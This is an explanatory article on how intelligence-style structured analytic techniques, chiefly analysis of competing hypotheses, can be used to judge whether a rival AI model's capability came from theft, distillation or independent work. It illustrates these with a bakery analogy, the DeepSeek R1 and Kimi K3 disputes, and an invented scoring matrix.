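# Structured analytic techniques for judging whether an AI capability was stolen or developed independently

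## What has to be told apart, and the tools for doing it

When an AI laboratory releases a leading model, a rival sometimes has one nearly as good within months. The rival may have stolen the work, trained on the leading model's answers, hired people who knew how the model was built, read the same published papers, or solved the same problems on its own. Governments and companies want to know which, because each answer calls for a different response, and they usually have to judge without seeing inside the rival's laboratory. One way to do this is to use structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that expose an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. Intelligence agencies adopted them for questions where evidence is scarce and someone may be hiding more of it.

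Outsiders can see the rival model's test scores, its answers to their questions, and whatever its makers publish. This evidence tends to fit more than one account of how the model was developed. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Within a week, a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model (Digital Journal, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, 2026). The researchers in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) saw no evidence for the accusation, and some of them pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

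### The routes a capability can take

Two routes are plainly theft. In the first, a rival steals the leader's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The rival can then run the model, so it gets the whole capability at once without paying for training. In the second, a rival steals code and research secrets, such as training software, unpublished methods and notes on failed experiments. It must still gather data, find chips and train its own model, but it wastes less time on approaches that don't work.

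Arguments about what counts as theft start with distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A rival sends the leading model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the leader's weights, only an ordinary paid account, at least until the leader notices and closes it. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Some people see distillation as reverse engineering, which American trade-secret law permits, and so as a breach of contract at most, while others call it theft because of the false accounts and disguised traffic.

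Governments have not settled the matter either. The translators' note to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued in the same statement that distillation is widespread in both countries. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents found Chinese entities using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the outputs of American models. These findings are hard to reconcile with the ministry's denial and are good evidence that the practice exists, but they do not show whether any particular model was trained this way.

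Staff who change employer carry knowledge with them, and most of this is lawful. Moonshot's founder, for example, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Fortune, 2026) and is free to use what he learned there. An engineer who leaves with a drive full of files has stolen secrets. The harder cases fall in between, such as an engineer who takes no files but remembers exactly which unpublished trick made the training run stable.

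The remaining routes are lawful. Published research includes papers, open code, and the model weights that some laboratories let anyone download. Independent invention means that the rival developed the capability itself. Convergence means that separate groups reached the same result without copying one another, which need not be a great coincidence because laboratories read the same papers and try to improve their scores on the same tests. Rivals also learn from a leader's release that the capability is possible, and security cannot hide that once the product is on sale.

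A rival might build a single model by using published designs, hiring two people from the leader, and distilling the leader's answers for one narrow skill such as writing code. So analysts also have to ask how much the copying contributed to the model's capability, or to how quickly the rival reached it. Much of the current disagreement is about this. In one example, both sides accept that distillation happens, but an American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

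### Where the techniques come from

The techniques go back to articles that Richards Heuer wrote for the CIA's analysts between 1978 and 1986 and collected in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer had spent 24 years on the operations side of the agency before he moved to analysis in 1975. He became interested in how analysts know what they think they know through the controversy over Yuriy Nosenko, a Soviet KGB defector who some CIA officers believed was a plant, and through a master's degree that introduced him to newer methods in social science.

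Heuer's argument rests on experiments in cognitive psychology. People form a view early and then select the evidence that fits it. More information often makes them more confident without making them more accurate. Heuer compares these biases to optical illusions, which persist even when people know about them. If awareness does not help much, analysts need a procedure that changes how they work, preferably on paper, where a colleague can find mistakes.

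The CIA had reasons to take the book seriously. In its introduction, Jack Davis, a long-serving CIA analyst, writes that Douglas MacEachin, who ran the agency's analysis directorate from 1993 to 1996, read papers at weekends that his staff had already published. MacEachin judged that roughly a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their conclusions, and that another third had a flawed one.

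Wide adoption came later. The RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reports that use of the techniques grew in the years after the agencies wrongly judged that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, a judgement the United States used to justify its 2003 invasion. The CIA's training school wrote a primer, and the US government issued its edition in 2009. By March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's counterpart to the CIA, had produced a companion volume, DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), for its own foundation courses. The introduction to CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* says it aims to help analysts cope with complexity, incomplete and ambiguous information, and the limits of the human mind, especially where an adversary conceals its intentions and capabilities. The guide sorts its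 techniques into three groups that expose assumptions and arguments, challenge the prevailing view, and stimulate new ideas, respectively.

Agencies adopted structured analytic techniques much faster than they tested them. In 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and methods specialists and found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its analysis.

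### Four ideas and a loaf of bread

Suppose a bakery is known for its honey and cardamom loaf. That spring, a second bakery two streets away starts selling a loaf that regular customers cannot tell from the original. The first bakery's owner remembers that her recipe card went missing in February, and she suspects theft.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is Heuer's technique of scoring each item of evidence against every hypothesis and favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The owner would naturally collect facts that fit theft. Using ACH, she also writes down the other explanations: the second baker bought her loaves and worked backwards, hired her former assistant, used the same old cookbook, or got there by trial and error. If receipts show that he was buying cardamom and throwing out failed batches throughout the previous autumn, that counts against theft but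 not against trial and error.

Diagnosticity is how well a piece of evidence separates the hypotheses. The matching taste has almost none, since she would expect it under every explanation on her list. Suppose her card misspells "cardamom" in an odd way, and a recipe sheet from the second bakery repeats the misspelling. That would be an excellent indicator, which is an observable fact that is more likely under one hypothesis than another. The likelihood ratio measures diagnosticity by dividing the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the other is true. If 80 percent of thieves would copy the misspelling and 1 percent of honest bakers would happen to make it, the ratio is 80.

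A base rate is how often something happens in a relevant class of cases, called the reference class, before anyone considers the evidence specific to this case. Here the reference class might be all lookalike loaves in the trade. Suppose 5 in 100 of them come from a stolen recipe. The owner learns that the second baker visited her kitchen in February, which she would expect of 80 percent of thieves and 20 percent of honest bakers. Out of 100 cases, 4 of the 5 thieves and 19 of the 95 honest bakers will have visited, so the chance that this visitor is a thief is 4 in 23, or about 17 percent. Most people guess far higher because, as Heuer explains, they focus on the particular case and ignore the base rate. ACH does not correct this by itself. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes the objection that the technique gives no weight to how plausible each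 hypothesis was at the outset.

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival reasons, organises and solves problems as the analyst's own side would. A baker does this when he says, "It took me three years, so he can't have done it in six months." The rival may have trained in a country where everybody bakes with cardamom, and he knew before he began that such a loaf would sell. Mirror-imaging can also mislead in the other direction, when an owner who would never steal a recipe cannot imagine that a fellow baker would. Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have nothing better to go on, but warns them against putting much confidence in the result.

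### The two errors, and who pays for them

An analyst who misjudges whether a capability was stolen or developed independently either misses a theft or makes a false accusation.

If analysts miss a theft, the leading laboratory and its investors suffer first, because they lose the advantage they paid for. The greater harm may come later, because nobody looks for the insider or fixes the network vulnerability. The next model then leaks too, and other laboratories with the same weakness get no warning. If the capability has military uses, the government and citizens of the laboratory's country are also harmed.

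A false accusation harms the rival laboratory, its staff and its customers. It can also lead to government penalties. The Chinese ministry made its statement on Kimi K3 in reply to a question about American threats of investigations and sanctions. Within the leading laboratory, employees with family or professional ties to the rival's country may come under suspicion. A false accusation also misleads the accusers. If officials believe that a rival can only copy, they will expect tighter security to preserve the lead, and they will be surprised when the rival catches up again despite it.

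With the same evidence, reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. In the bakery example, an owner who accuses every lookalike baker who visited her kitchen will catch 4 of the 5 thieves and wrong 19 honest people. If she accuses nobody, she wrongs nobody but misses all 5 thieves. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, separates how well an analyst can recognize theft from how ready she is to allege it. The National Research Council recommends the theory to intelligence analysts because these are hard to tell apart from outside. If only one of two analysts with the same evidence alleges theft, she may understand the case better or may just be readier to accuse. Greater readiness reduces missed thefts only by adding false accusations, but evidence that is more diagnostic can reduce one error without increasing the other. An owner who accuses only when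 the misspelling is repeated still catches 4 of the 5 thieves, and wrongs about one honest baker instead of 19.

How readily an analyst should conclude that a capability was stolen depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. The laboratory that lost its lead is harmed by a missed theft but little by a false accusation. The accused laboratory is in the opposite position, and will attribute any similarity to independent development. Neither is a good judge of how much evidence a finding of theft should require, and an analyst who works for one of them will feel pressure to favor its side.

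An analyst can also decline to choose. Davis argues that intelligence leaders should treat "We do not know" as a sign of sound analysis. That answer avoids both wrongly finding theft and wrongly ruling it out, but a government still has to decide whether to impose sanctions, and a laboratory whether to search for a leak. Both need estimates of how likely each route is relative to the others, even when none stands out.

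## Turning an accusation into hypotheses that can be tested

An analyst has to decide what "it was stolen" means before putting a probability on it. A dispute from January 2025 shows the difficulty. On 20 January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 roughly matched o1, the first model of this kind, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. By the end of the month, OpenAI had told reporters that DeepSeek might have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for US commerce secretary, went further at his confirmation hearing, saying, "They stole things. They broke in" (VOA, *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT fuels debate over AI building blocks*, 2025). But Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote publicly that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

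In these statements, OpenAI was talking about training data, Lutnick about a break-in, and Chen about ideas. Anyone who asks only whether DeepSeek stole R1 has to treat the statements as competing answers and pick one.

### Taking, use and contribution

An accusation of theft usually combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that someone at the rival took something, that the rival used it in the product, and that it improved the product or sped up its development.

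The victim holds most of the evidence that something was taken. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, which the company says used fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's investigators relied on network addresses and request metadata, and they traced the accounts to specific researchers. If the attribution is right, it establishes that DeepSeek took Claude's outputs.

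Evidence that a laboratory collected a leading competitor's outputs does not show that it used them to build the disputed model. The laboratory may have wanted them only to compare with its own model's answers. It may have trained a trial model on them and dropped the idea after disappointing results, or used them in a different product. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), OpenAI wrote in a February 2026 memo to Congress that Chinese companies and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competing models through distillation. That describes what the outputs would be useful for, but does not establish how they were used.

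The rival can also use the leading model's outputs in more than one way. It can train its own model to imitate the answers, have the leading model write practice tasks, or have it grade the answers of the model in training. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. An analyst who searches the rival's model only for borrowed phrases could easily miss this kind of use.

Outsiders have followed the material furthest in the case of MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign of more than 13 million exchanges before MiniMax released the model it was training, and matched the timing to the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is good evidence that MiniMax wanted Claude's outputs for a model it was then training. It doesn't show how much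 the outputs improved MiniMax's model, because outsiders have no copy trained without them for comparison.

Measuring what copied material contributed always means comparing the existing product with the one the rival would have built without that material. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, *Nature*, 2025) describes such a comparison on a smaller scale. The team took a mid-sized open model from Alibaba and trained one version by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. It made a second version by distillation, training the model on answers written by R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reinforcement-learning version scored 47.0 percent and the distilled version 72.6 percent. So distillation can account for a large part of a capability,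 at least when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Only the rival can run this experiment on its own flagship model.

Accusers tend to report volume, which is a poor substitute for a comparison. Anthropic asserts that the Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but supports this with counts of exchanges. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in the Chinese industry as a whole. A small count does not prove a small contribution, because a few thousand well-chosen tasks can improve a model a great deal. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek could therefore still have mattered to a large model, even though DeepSeek used over five times as many samples from R1 (800,000) to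 train its small distilled models.

Uncertainty compounds when each claim depends on the one before it. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a rival took a leader's outputs. If it did, she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the rival used them in its product, and if it used them, a 30 percent chance that they were the main reason for the product's quality. The chance that copying mainly explains the quality is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3, or about 19 percent, so reporting only the 90 percent figure would mislead readers. It would also be a mistake to assume that a laboratory took nothing because it could have built its model unaided. If it did take something, the victim still needs to fix the leak.

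### Writing hypotheses that exclude one another

Competing hypotheses must be mutually exclusive. "DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models" and "DeepSeek developed R1 itself" are not, because a laboratory can do both. An analyst who sets them against each other will count every sign of original work as evidence against distillation, and every suspicious user account as evidence against original work.

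Most real cases mix copying with independent work, so the hypotheses are best separated by how much the copied material contributed: nothing, a minor part or the main part. Each case then fits exactly one hypothesis, provided the analyst sets the borders before looking at the evidence. One workable rule is to imagine the rival repeating the work with the same staff, chips and time, but without the copied material. If it would lose at least half of the improvement, the contribution was main. If it would lose a noticeable amount but less than half, the contribution was minor. Another border would work as well as half, but an analyst who leaves it open will be tempted to move it later to suit the conclusion.

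Applied to R1's mathematical reasoning and OpenAI's outputs, with DeepSeek's earlier V3 model as the starting point, the list might look like this:

| Contribution | Hypothesis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | DeepSeek did not train R1 on outputs it had collected from OpenAI's models, or they made no noticeable difference. | Tests or training records showing that such outputs improved R1's reasoning |
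| Minor | DeepSeek trained R1 on such outputs, and without them R1 would have lost less than half of its gain over V3. | Training records with no such outputs in them, or repeated failures to make the published method work without them |
| Main | DeepSeek trained R1 on such outputs, and without them R1 would have lost at least half of its gain over V3. | Other laboratories achieving most of the gain with the published method and no such outputs |

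Each hypothesis on the list specifies one product, one capability and one kind of copied material. "DeepSeek copies American AI" specifies none of these, so almost any discovery about the company could seem to confirm it. Each hypothesis also comes with a finding that would count against it, and a hypothesis that no finding could count against does not belong on the list.

The hypotheses must also all use the same measure of how much the copied material contributed. If a rival would have reached the same result four months later without the material, copying saved it four months but added no capability in the long run. A government that wants to preserve a lead may care mostly about time, and it can define the hypotheses by ranges of time saved instead of capability gained. But an analyst who switches between the two measures halfway through can make the same contribution look trivial or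 decisive.

Stolen weights, copied outputs and copied development secrets each need a separate list of hypotheses, since a rival may have used any combination of them. Their contributions need not add up to 100%. If an input counts as the main contributor whenever the capability would have failed without it, several inputs can qualify, just as a loaf needs both flour and yeast. A finding that a rival's own research was indispensable therefore does not rule out that copied data was indispensable too.

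Hypotheses should leave out words that judge the conduct, such as "inappropriately." When OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models, it combined a factual claim about training with a claim about its terms of service. A lawyer can accept the factual claim and still doubt the legal one. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School, for example, told VOA that OpenAI would not have much of a case even if DeepSeek had trained on its data.

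The DeepSeek-AI Team acknowledges that some of the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Any laboratory that trains on the recent web is in much the same position. If accidental exposure counted as copying, almost no new model would fit the "none" band, and the band would be useless. The table therefore covers only outputs that DeepSeek collected, and accidental exposure needs a separate hypothesis.

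### When the true hypothesis is missing

A method that compares a list of hypotheses can at best identify the strongest one listed. If the true explanation is missing, the probability it should have received goes to the listed hypothesis that most resembles it.

Leaving out a hypothesis can badly distort an analyst's conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Imagine 100 cases in which a rival has matched a leader. Copied outputs contributed nothing in 40 of them, played a minor part in another 40, and played the main part in 20. Suppose suspicious traffic appears in the leader's logs in 5 percent of the cases with no contribution, 80 percent of those with a minor one, and 90 percent of those with a main one. That makes 2, 32 and 18 cases, so if the leader finds such traffic, the chance that copying was the main contributor is 18 in 52, or 35 percent. An analyst who considered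 only "they built it themselves" (no contribution) and "they copied it" (a main contribution) would leave out the 32 cases with a minor contribution and get 18 in 20, or 90 percent, even if she read the logs and did the arithmetic correctly.

Omitting accidental exposure would have distorted the R1 case in a similar way. Charles Mok of Stanford recounts in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that some users found DeepSeek's models introducing themselves as Microsoft's AI or as built on GPT-4. A model might do this because DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, or because it was trained on thousands of web pages of ChatGPT's answers. An analyst who considered only distillation and no contact with OpenAI's outputs would therefore treat these introductions as much stronger evidence of distillation than they are.

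The missing hypothesis can also be a different route, such as help from a supplier. In January 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), a congressional committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, about the chipmaker Nvidia's engagement with DeepSeek. Nvidia describes such work as promoting the AI "ecosystem". If that work included engineering help, DeepSeek may owe some of its efficiency to an American supplier, and an analyst who considered only theft and independent development would miss that explanation.

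Adding "something else" to the list of hypotheses is of limited use because it is too vague for analysts to work out what evidence to expect if it were true. It is more useful as a reminder that the list may be incomplete. If evidence keeps arriving that would be surprising under every named hypothesis, analysts should stop scoring and rewrite the list. The list can also get too long, so analysts can combine two hypotheses that lead to the same expectations and call for the same response.

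### What the evidence supports in the case of R1

OpenAI's allegation began with a suspicion that data had been taken. According to reports that Mok collects, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in the autumn of 2024 that someone was drawing large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface, and they suspected DeepSeek. On 29 January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, called the evidence "substantial", but OpenAI had not made it public, as the investment specialist Johnny Zou pointed out to VOA. OpenAI was alleging the misuse of access that it sold to customers, which did not require a break-in of the kind Lutnick described.

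Chen's remark was about how DeepSeek's researchers got their ideas. It deserves weight because he knew the ideas behind o1 and his employer had nothing to gain from crediting a competitor with them. It counts against the hypothesis that DeepSeek obtained o1's method from inside OpenAI, but it has little bearing on what was in DeepSeek's training data.

So the allegation and the remark can both be true. DeepSeek's researchers might have worked out for themselves that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to reason at length, while colleagues gathered OpenAI's outputs to teach the model to write helpful replies. The outputs would then have contributed little or nothing to the model's reasoning. But if the researchers had the idea independently and still needed OpenAI's outputs to make it work, the contribution would have been large. Both statements fit either case, so the analyst has to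 look at how DeepSeek made the model to judge the size of the contribution.

The DeepSeek-AI Team writes that it trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of that training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers also told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated. Neither denial covers the non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3 and then used again to train R1. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check the denials or the source of those examples.

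Analysts can check whether DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method works. DeepSeek applied it to a small Alibaba model that could not have learned from o1's reasoning, because it was released in August 2024, a month before o1. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 percent for the standard instruction-tuned version. Within a week of R1's release, researchers in Hong Kong reported a similar result. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes how they trained another small model on only 8,000 mathematics problems and raised its AIME score from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. These scores are far below R1's 79.8 percent, and the models are much smaller, so the experiments do not show what went into R1. But they make it harder to argue that R1's reasoning must have come from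 OpenAI's.

Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, reached much the same view. He told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had no OpenAI examples in its training, but that replications suggested the method was probably good enough without them. The replications are evidence that OpenAI examples were not the main source of R1's reasoning ability. They do little to show whether the examples made a minor contribution or none, because the method would be expected to work in either case.

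The parts of the model that were not new have a public history. Mercer and colleagues trace V3's design, which divides the model into specialised smaller ones, through a 2020 Google system and a paper that DeepSeek published in January 2024. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports a broader point by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: DeepSeek's researchers had new ideas but built on research that others had published. The near-simultaneous release of Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model, also suggests that more than one laboratory could have arrived at the ideas.

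In the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (April 2025), analysts assessed each possible route separately. They could not determine whether DeepSeek had stolen model weights, but thought it unlikely because they saw no secondary signs of theft. They thought DeepSeek had probably distilled a strong model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. They had no straightforward test for whether DeepSeek had copied stages of another company's development process, and they noted that many proprietary systems build on published academic research.

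The absence of secondary signs is weak evidence that the weights were not stolen, since the analysts say that probably only the victim would notice such a theft. The public complaint of distillation by OpenAI, the likely victim, is better evidence. The analysts judged distillation likely on the basis of incentive and opportunity, since it saves a laboratory from paying people to write and rate example answers. That argument would apply to almost any laboratory in DeepSeek's position. It also concerns preference tuning, the stage at which a model learns what kind of answer people like, so the analysts could be right about distillation while Chen was right about the reasoning. To get better evidence, the analysts proposed distilling different models into freshly trained ones and measuring which traces of the original model's language survive. Analysts could then look for the same traces in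 a suspect model.

Staff who change employers can also take development secrets with them. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of 201 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Of these, 111 had been affiliated only with Chinese institutions, while 49 had worked or studied at an American one, 31 of them for a single year. These figures don't support the idea that DeepSeek was built mainly by recruits from American laboratories. However, affiliations are an incomplete record of jobs at companies that publish little, and one well-placed recruit could be enough to pass on important secrets.

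Together, the evidence makes it plausible that DeepSeek took OpenAI's outputs and used some of them somewhere in its models, but unlikely that they were the main source of R1's reasoning. The only public evidence of stolen weights is Lutnick's assertion, which gave no details.

### Later allegations against DeepSeek

The allegations since then mostly concern newer models. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI, in its February 2026 memo, said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from. Just Security also quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) said the purpose was to train R1's successor. Anthropic published its count of 150,000 exchanges eleven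 days after the memo. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) reported that three US security agencies had named DeepSeek in a September advisory on distillation. At the end of October, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) relayed allegations that both companies had trained newer models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

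These allegations come from several organisations with access to different records. They make it considerably more likely that DeepSeek collects American models' outputs, and somewhat more likely that it was already doing so in 2024. They provide almost no evidence of how much those outputs contributed to R1.

Even so, later accounts have stated the claim about R1 with more certainty. Within days, Entrepreneur was describing OpenAI's "some evidence" as "proof". In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack "to create its model R1". He added that a DeepSeek paper described using "external data" to improve R1, but that phrase could also cover ordinary web pages.

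## Scoring evidence with analysis of competing hypotheses

After writing out the hypotheses, an analyst has to compare each one with all the evidence, which is more than most people can do in their heads. Heuer's book chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* addresses this by putting the hypotheses and evidence in one table, and describes eight steps for building the table and drawing conclusions from it.

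An invented example illustrates the steps. A laboratory called Aster sells the best model for writing software. Nine months after its release, a rival called Brook brings out an equally good model, and the press reports that Brook has Aster's internal training code.

### Building the matrix

The first step is to list the hypotheses. Heuer recommends doing this in a group of people with different backgrounds, who name every possibility before anyone judges how likely it is. People are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and they underestimate what they have missed. Heuer describes an experiment in which mechanics used a diagram of possible causes to estimate how often each one was the reason a car failed to start. When the researchers left out three of the main causes, the mechanics raised their estimate for "other problems" by only half as much as was needed to cover the missing causes.

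The group can drop a hypothesis if there is positive evidence against it, but not just because nothing supports it yet. Heuer's example is deception, which leaves little evidence when a rival does it well. He also suggests grouping hypotheses if there are more than seven.

In the invented case, the group settles on three hypotheses about the largest source of Brook's improvement: code stolen from Aster, distillation from the outputs of Aster's model, or independent work, which here includes the use of published research. Only one can be true, because the improvement can have only one largest source.

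Next, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments. Heuer counts the analyst's own assumptions about the rival's goals and habits as evidence, because they often strongly influence the conclusion. For each hypothesis, the analyst asks what she would expect to see if it were true and, if she doesn't see it, why not. For example, if Brook had relied mainly on Aster's outputs, it would have needed a great many of them, and Aster's records should show unusual traffic. They show none, so the analyst adds the absence of unusual traffic to the list.

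In the third step she draws up a matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Working one row at a time, she marks each item as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable (N/A) under each hypothesis. An I means the item would be surprising, though not necessarily impossible, if the hypothesis were true. Working along the rows makes her check whether evidence for her favourite explanation fits the others equally well.

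| Evidence (invented) | Code stolen | Outputs distilled | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A newspaper reports that Brook has Aster's code | C | I | I |
| 2. A news agency reports the same | C | I | I |
| 3. A senator says the same in a speech | C | I | I |
| 4. Brook's model equals Aster's on programming tests | C | C | C |
| 5. Brook publishes dated notes on eight months of failed experiments before it found a method that worked | I | I | C |
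| 6. Brook publishes its training code, which has nothing distinctive in common with Aster's | I | C | C |
| 7. Aster's records show no unusual customer traffic | N/A | I | C |
| **Number of inconsistencies** | **2** | **5** | **3** |

Row 5 counts against both kinds of copying because a laboratory with working code, or a large stock of good answers to imitate, would have had less reason to spend eight months on failed attempts. Row 7 does not apply to stolen code, since a thief with the code has no need to query the model.

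The fourth step is to refine the matrix. The analyst rewords hypotheses that turned out to be vague, adds any that are missing, and combines those that the evidence cannot separate. She also moves evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate list. Here she moves row 4, because Brook's test scores fit every hypothesis, even though they started the dispute.

Sometimes most of the evidence does not help distinguish between the hypotheses. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a matrix, made with the help of a language model, that compared two opposed five-year judgements about dependence on China for magnets. Much of the evidence described problems that both judgements shared, such as limited domestic production, so it could not show which was right. An analyst who looked at only one judgement could easily have mistaken that evidence for support.

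### Trying to disprove each hypothesis

In the fifth step, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each hypothesis. She counts the inconsistencies and provisionally favours the hypothesis with the fewest. She does not count the C entries, because facts that fit a hypothesis prove little if they also fit its competitors. In the matrix above, stolen code has two inconsistencies, independent work has three and distillation has five.

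Heuer takes this rule from the scientific practice of testing a theory by trying to refute it, and he shows why it is needed with an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason. Wason gave people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the underlying rule by proposing other sequences. Those who suspected "ascending even numbers" tended to propose more ascending even numbers, and Wason told them these fitted. The real rule was any three ascending numbers, which they could have discovered by trying odd ones. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had the answer, and none of the 51 participants were when another researcher repeated the experiment.

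Intelligence analysts can seldom rule out a hypothesis with a single piece of evidence, as Wason's participants could rule out a wrong answer with one well-chosen sequence. Heuer accepts that analysts' evidence usually makes a hypothesis unlikely without eliminating it. The count of inconsistencies therefore gives a rough ranking that the analyst has to examine before relying on it.

That examination is the sixth step. She goes back to the few items that decide the ranking and asks what would happen if they were wrong or misleading. The stolen-code hypothesis leads because of rows 1 to 3, so she traces each report to its source. The newspaper, the news agency and the senator all got their information from the same official and had no other source. She merges the rows into one item, an official's statement that Brook has the code, and counts again.

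| Inconsistencies | Code stolen | Outputs distilled | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports counted separately | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Three reports merged into one | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The hypothesis of independent development now ranks first, although nobody has learned anything new about Brook. The original ranking depended on how many people had repeated the official's statement.

Heuer warns elsewhere in the book that many related reports may be no more informative than one. *Formal and empirical research on cascaded inference in jurisprudence* describes experiments in which people who had to combine a large amount of evidence in their heads double-counted or overvalued redundant testimony. A matrix can make this problem worse by giving each report its own row, but it also makes the redundancy easy to find if the analyst adds a column for the original source. She can't rely on software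 to find it for her. The program in *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013), which combines evidence to identify military targets, depends on its human operator to notice when two intelligence reports quote the same source. If the senator had also seen intercepted messages about the code, those would deserve their own row.

The analyst should be just as strict with evidence against theft. Rows 5 and 6 are different facts, but both come from Brook, which could have written the notes afterwards and rewritten its code before publishing it. If she removes both rows, stolen code has no inconsistencies, independent work has one and distillation has two, so stolen code leads again. Heuer advises analysts who suspect deception to consider the possible deceiver's motive, opportunity, means and costs. The obvious next step is to find someone outside Brook who saw the notes while the experiments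 were under way.

In the seventh step, the analyst reports how likely the hypotheses are relative to one another and why she rejected the weaker ones. Heuer points out that "probably" could mean anything from 55 to 85 percent, so a reader who acts on the judgment has a 15 to 45 percent chance of being wrong. In this case she might write that independent work has the least evidence against it, that this finding depends on documents from Brook, and that theft remains a serious possibility.

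Finally, she names future observations that would change her judgement. She would consider theft more likely if a second source with its own access to Brook's files confirmed the official's statement, or if outside researchers repeatedly failed to make Brook's published method work. Writing these observations down now will make them harder to explain away later.

### Adding weights

Heuer allows a double minus for especially strong evidence against a hypothesis, and later versions of the technique turned such marks into numbers. *ACH0* (Good, Shrager and colleagues, 2004) describes a program developed with Heuer at the research company PARC. An ordinary inconsistency counts one point against a hypothesis and a strong one counts two. The analyst also weights each item of evidence by its reliability. High-weight evidence counts double and low-weight evidence counts half, so a single entry can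 be worth from half a point to four points.

These weights can decide the Brook case. If the analyst believes the official saw the stolen code himself, she gives his statement a high weight and marks it as strongly inconsistent with independent work. Independent work then has four points against it and stolen code still has two, so stolen code leads. If she thinks he was passing on a rumour, she gives the statement a low weight and marks it as an ordinary inconsistency. Independent work then leads, with only half a point against it. The program adds up the points correctly either way, but the result depends on her opinion of one official.

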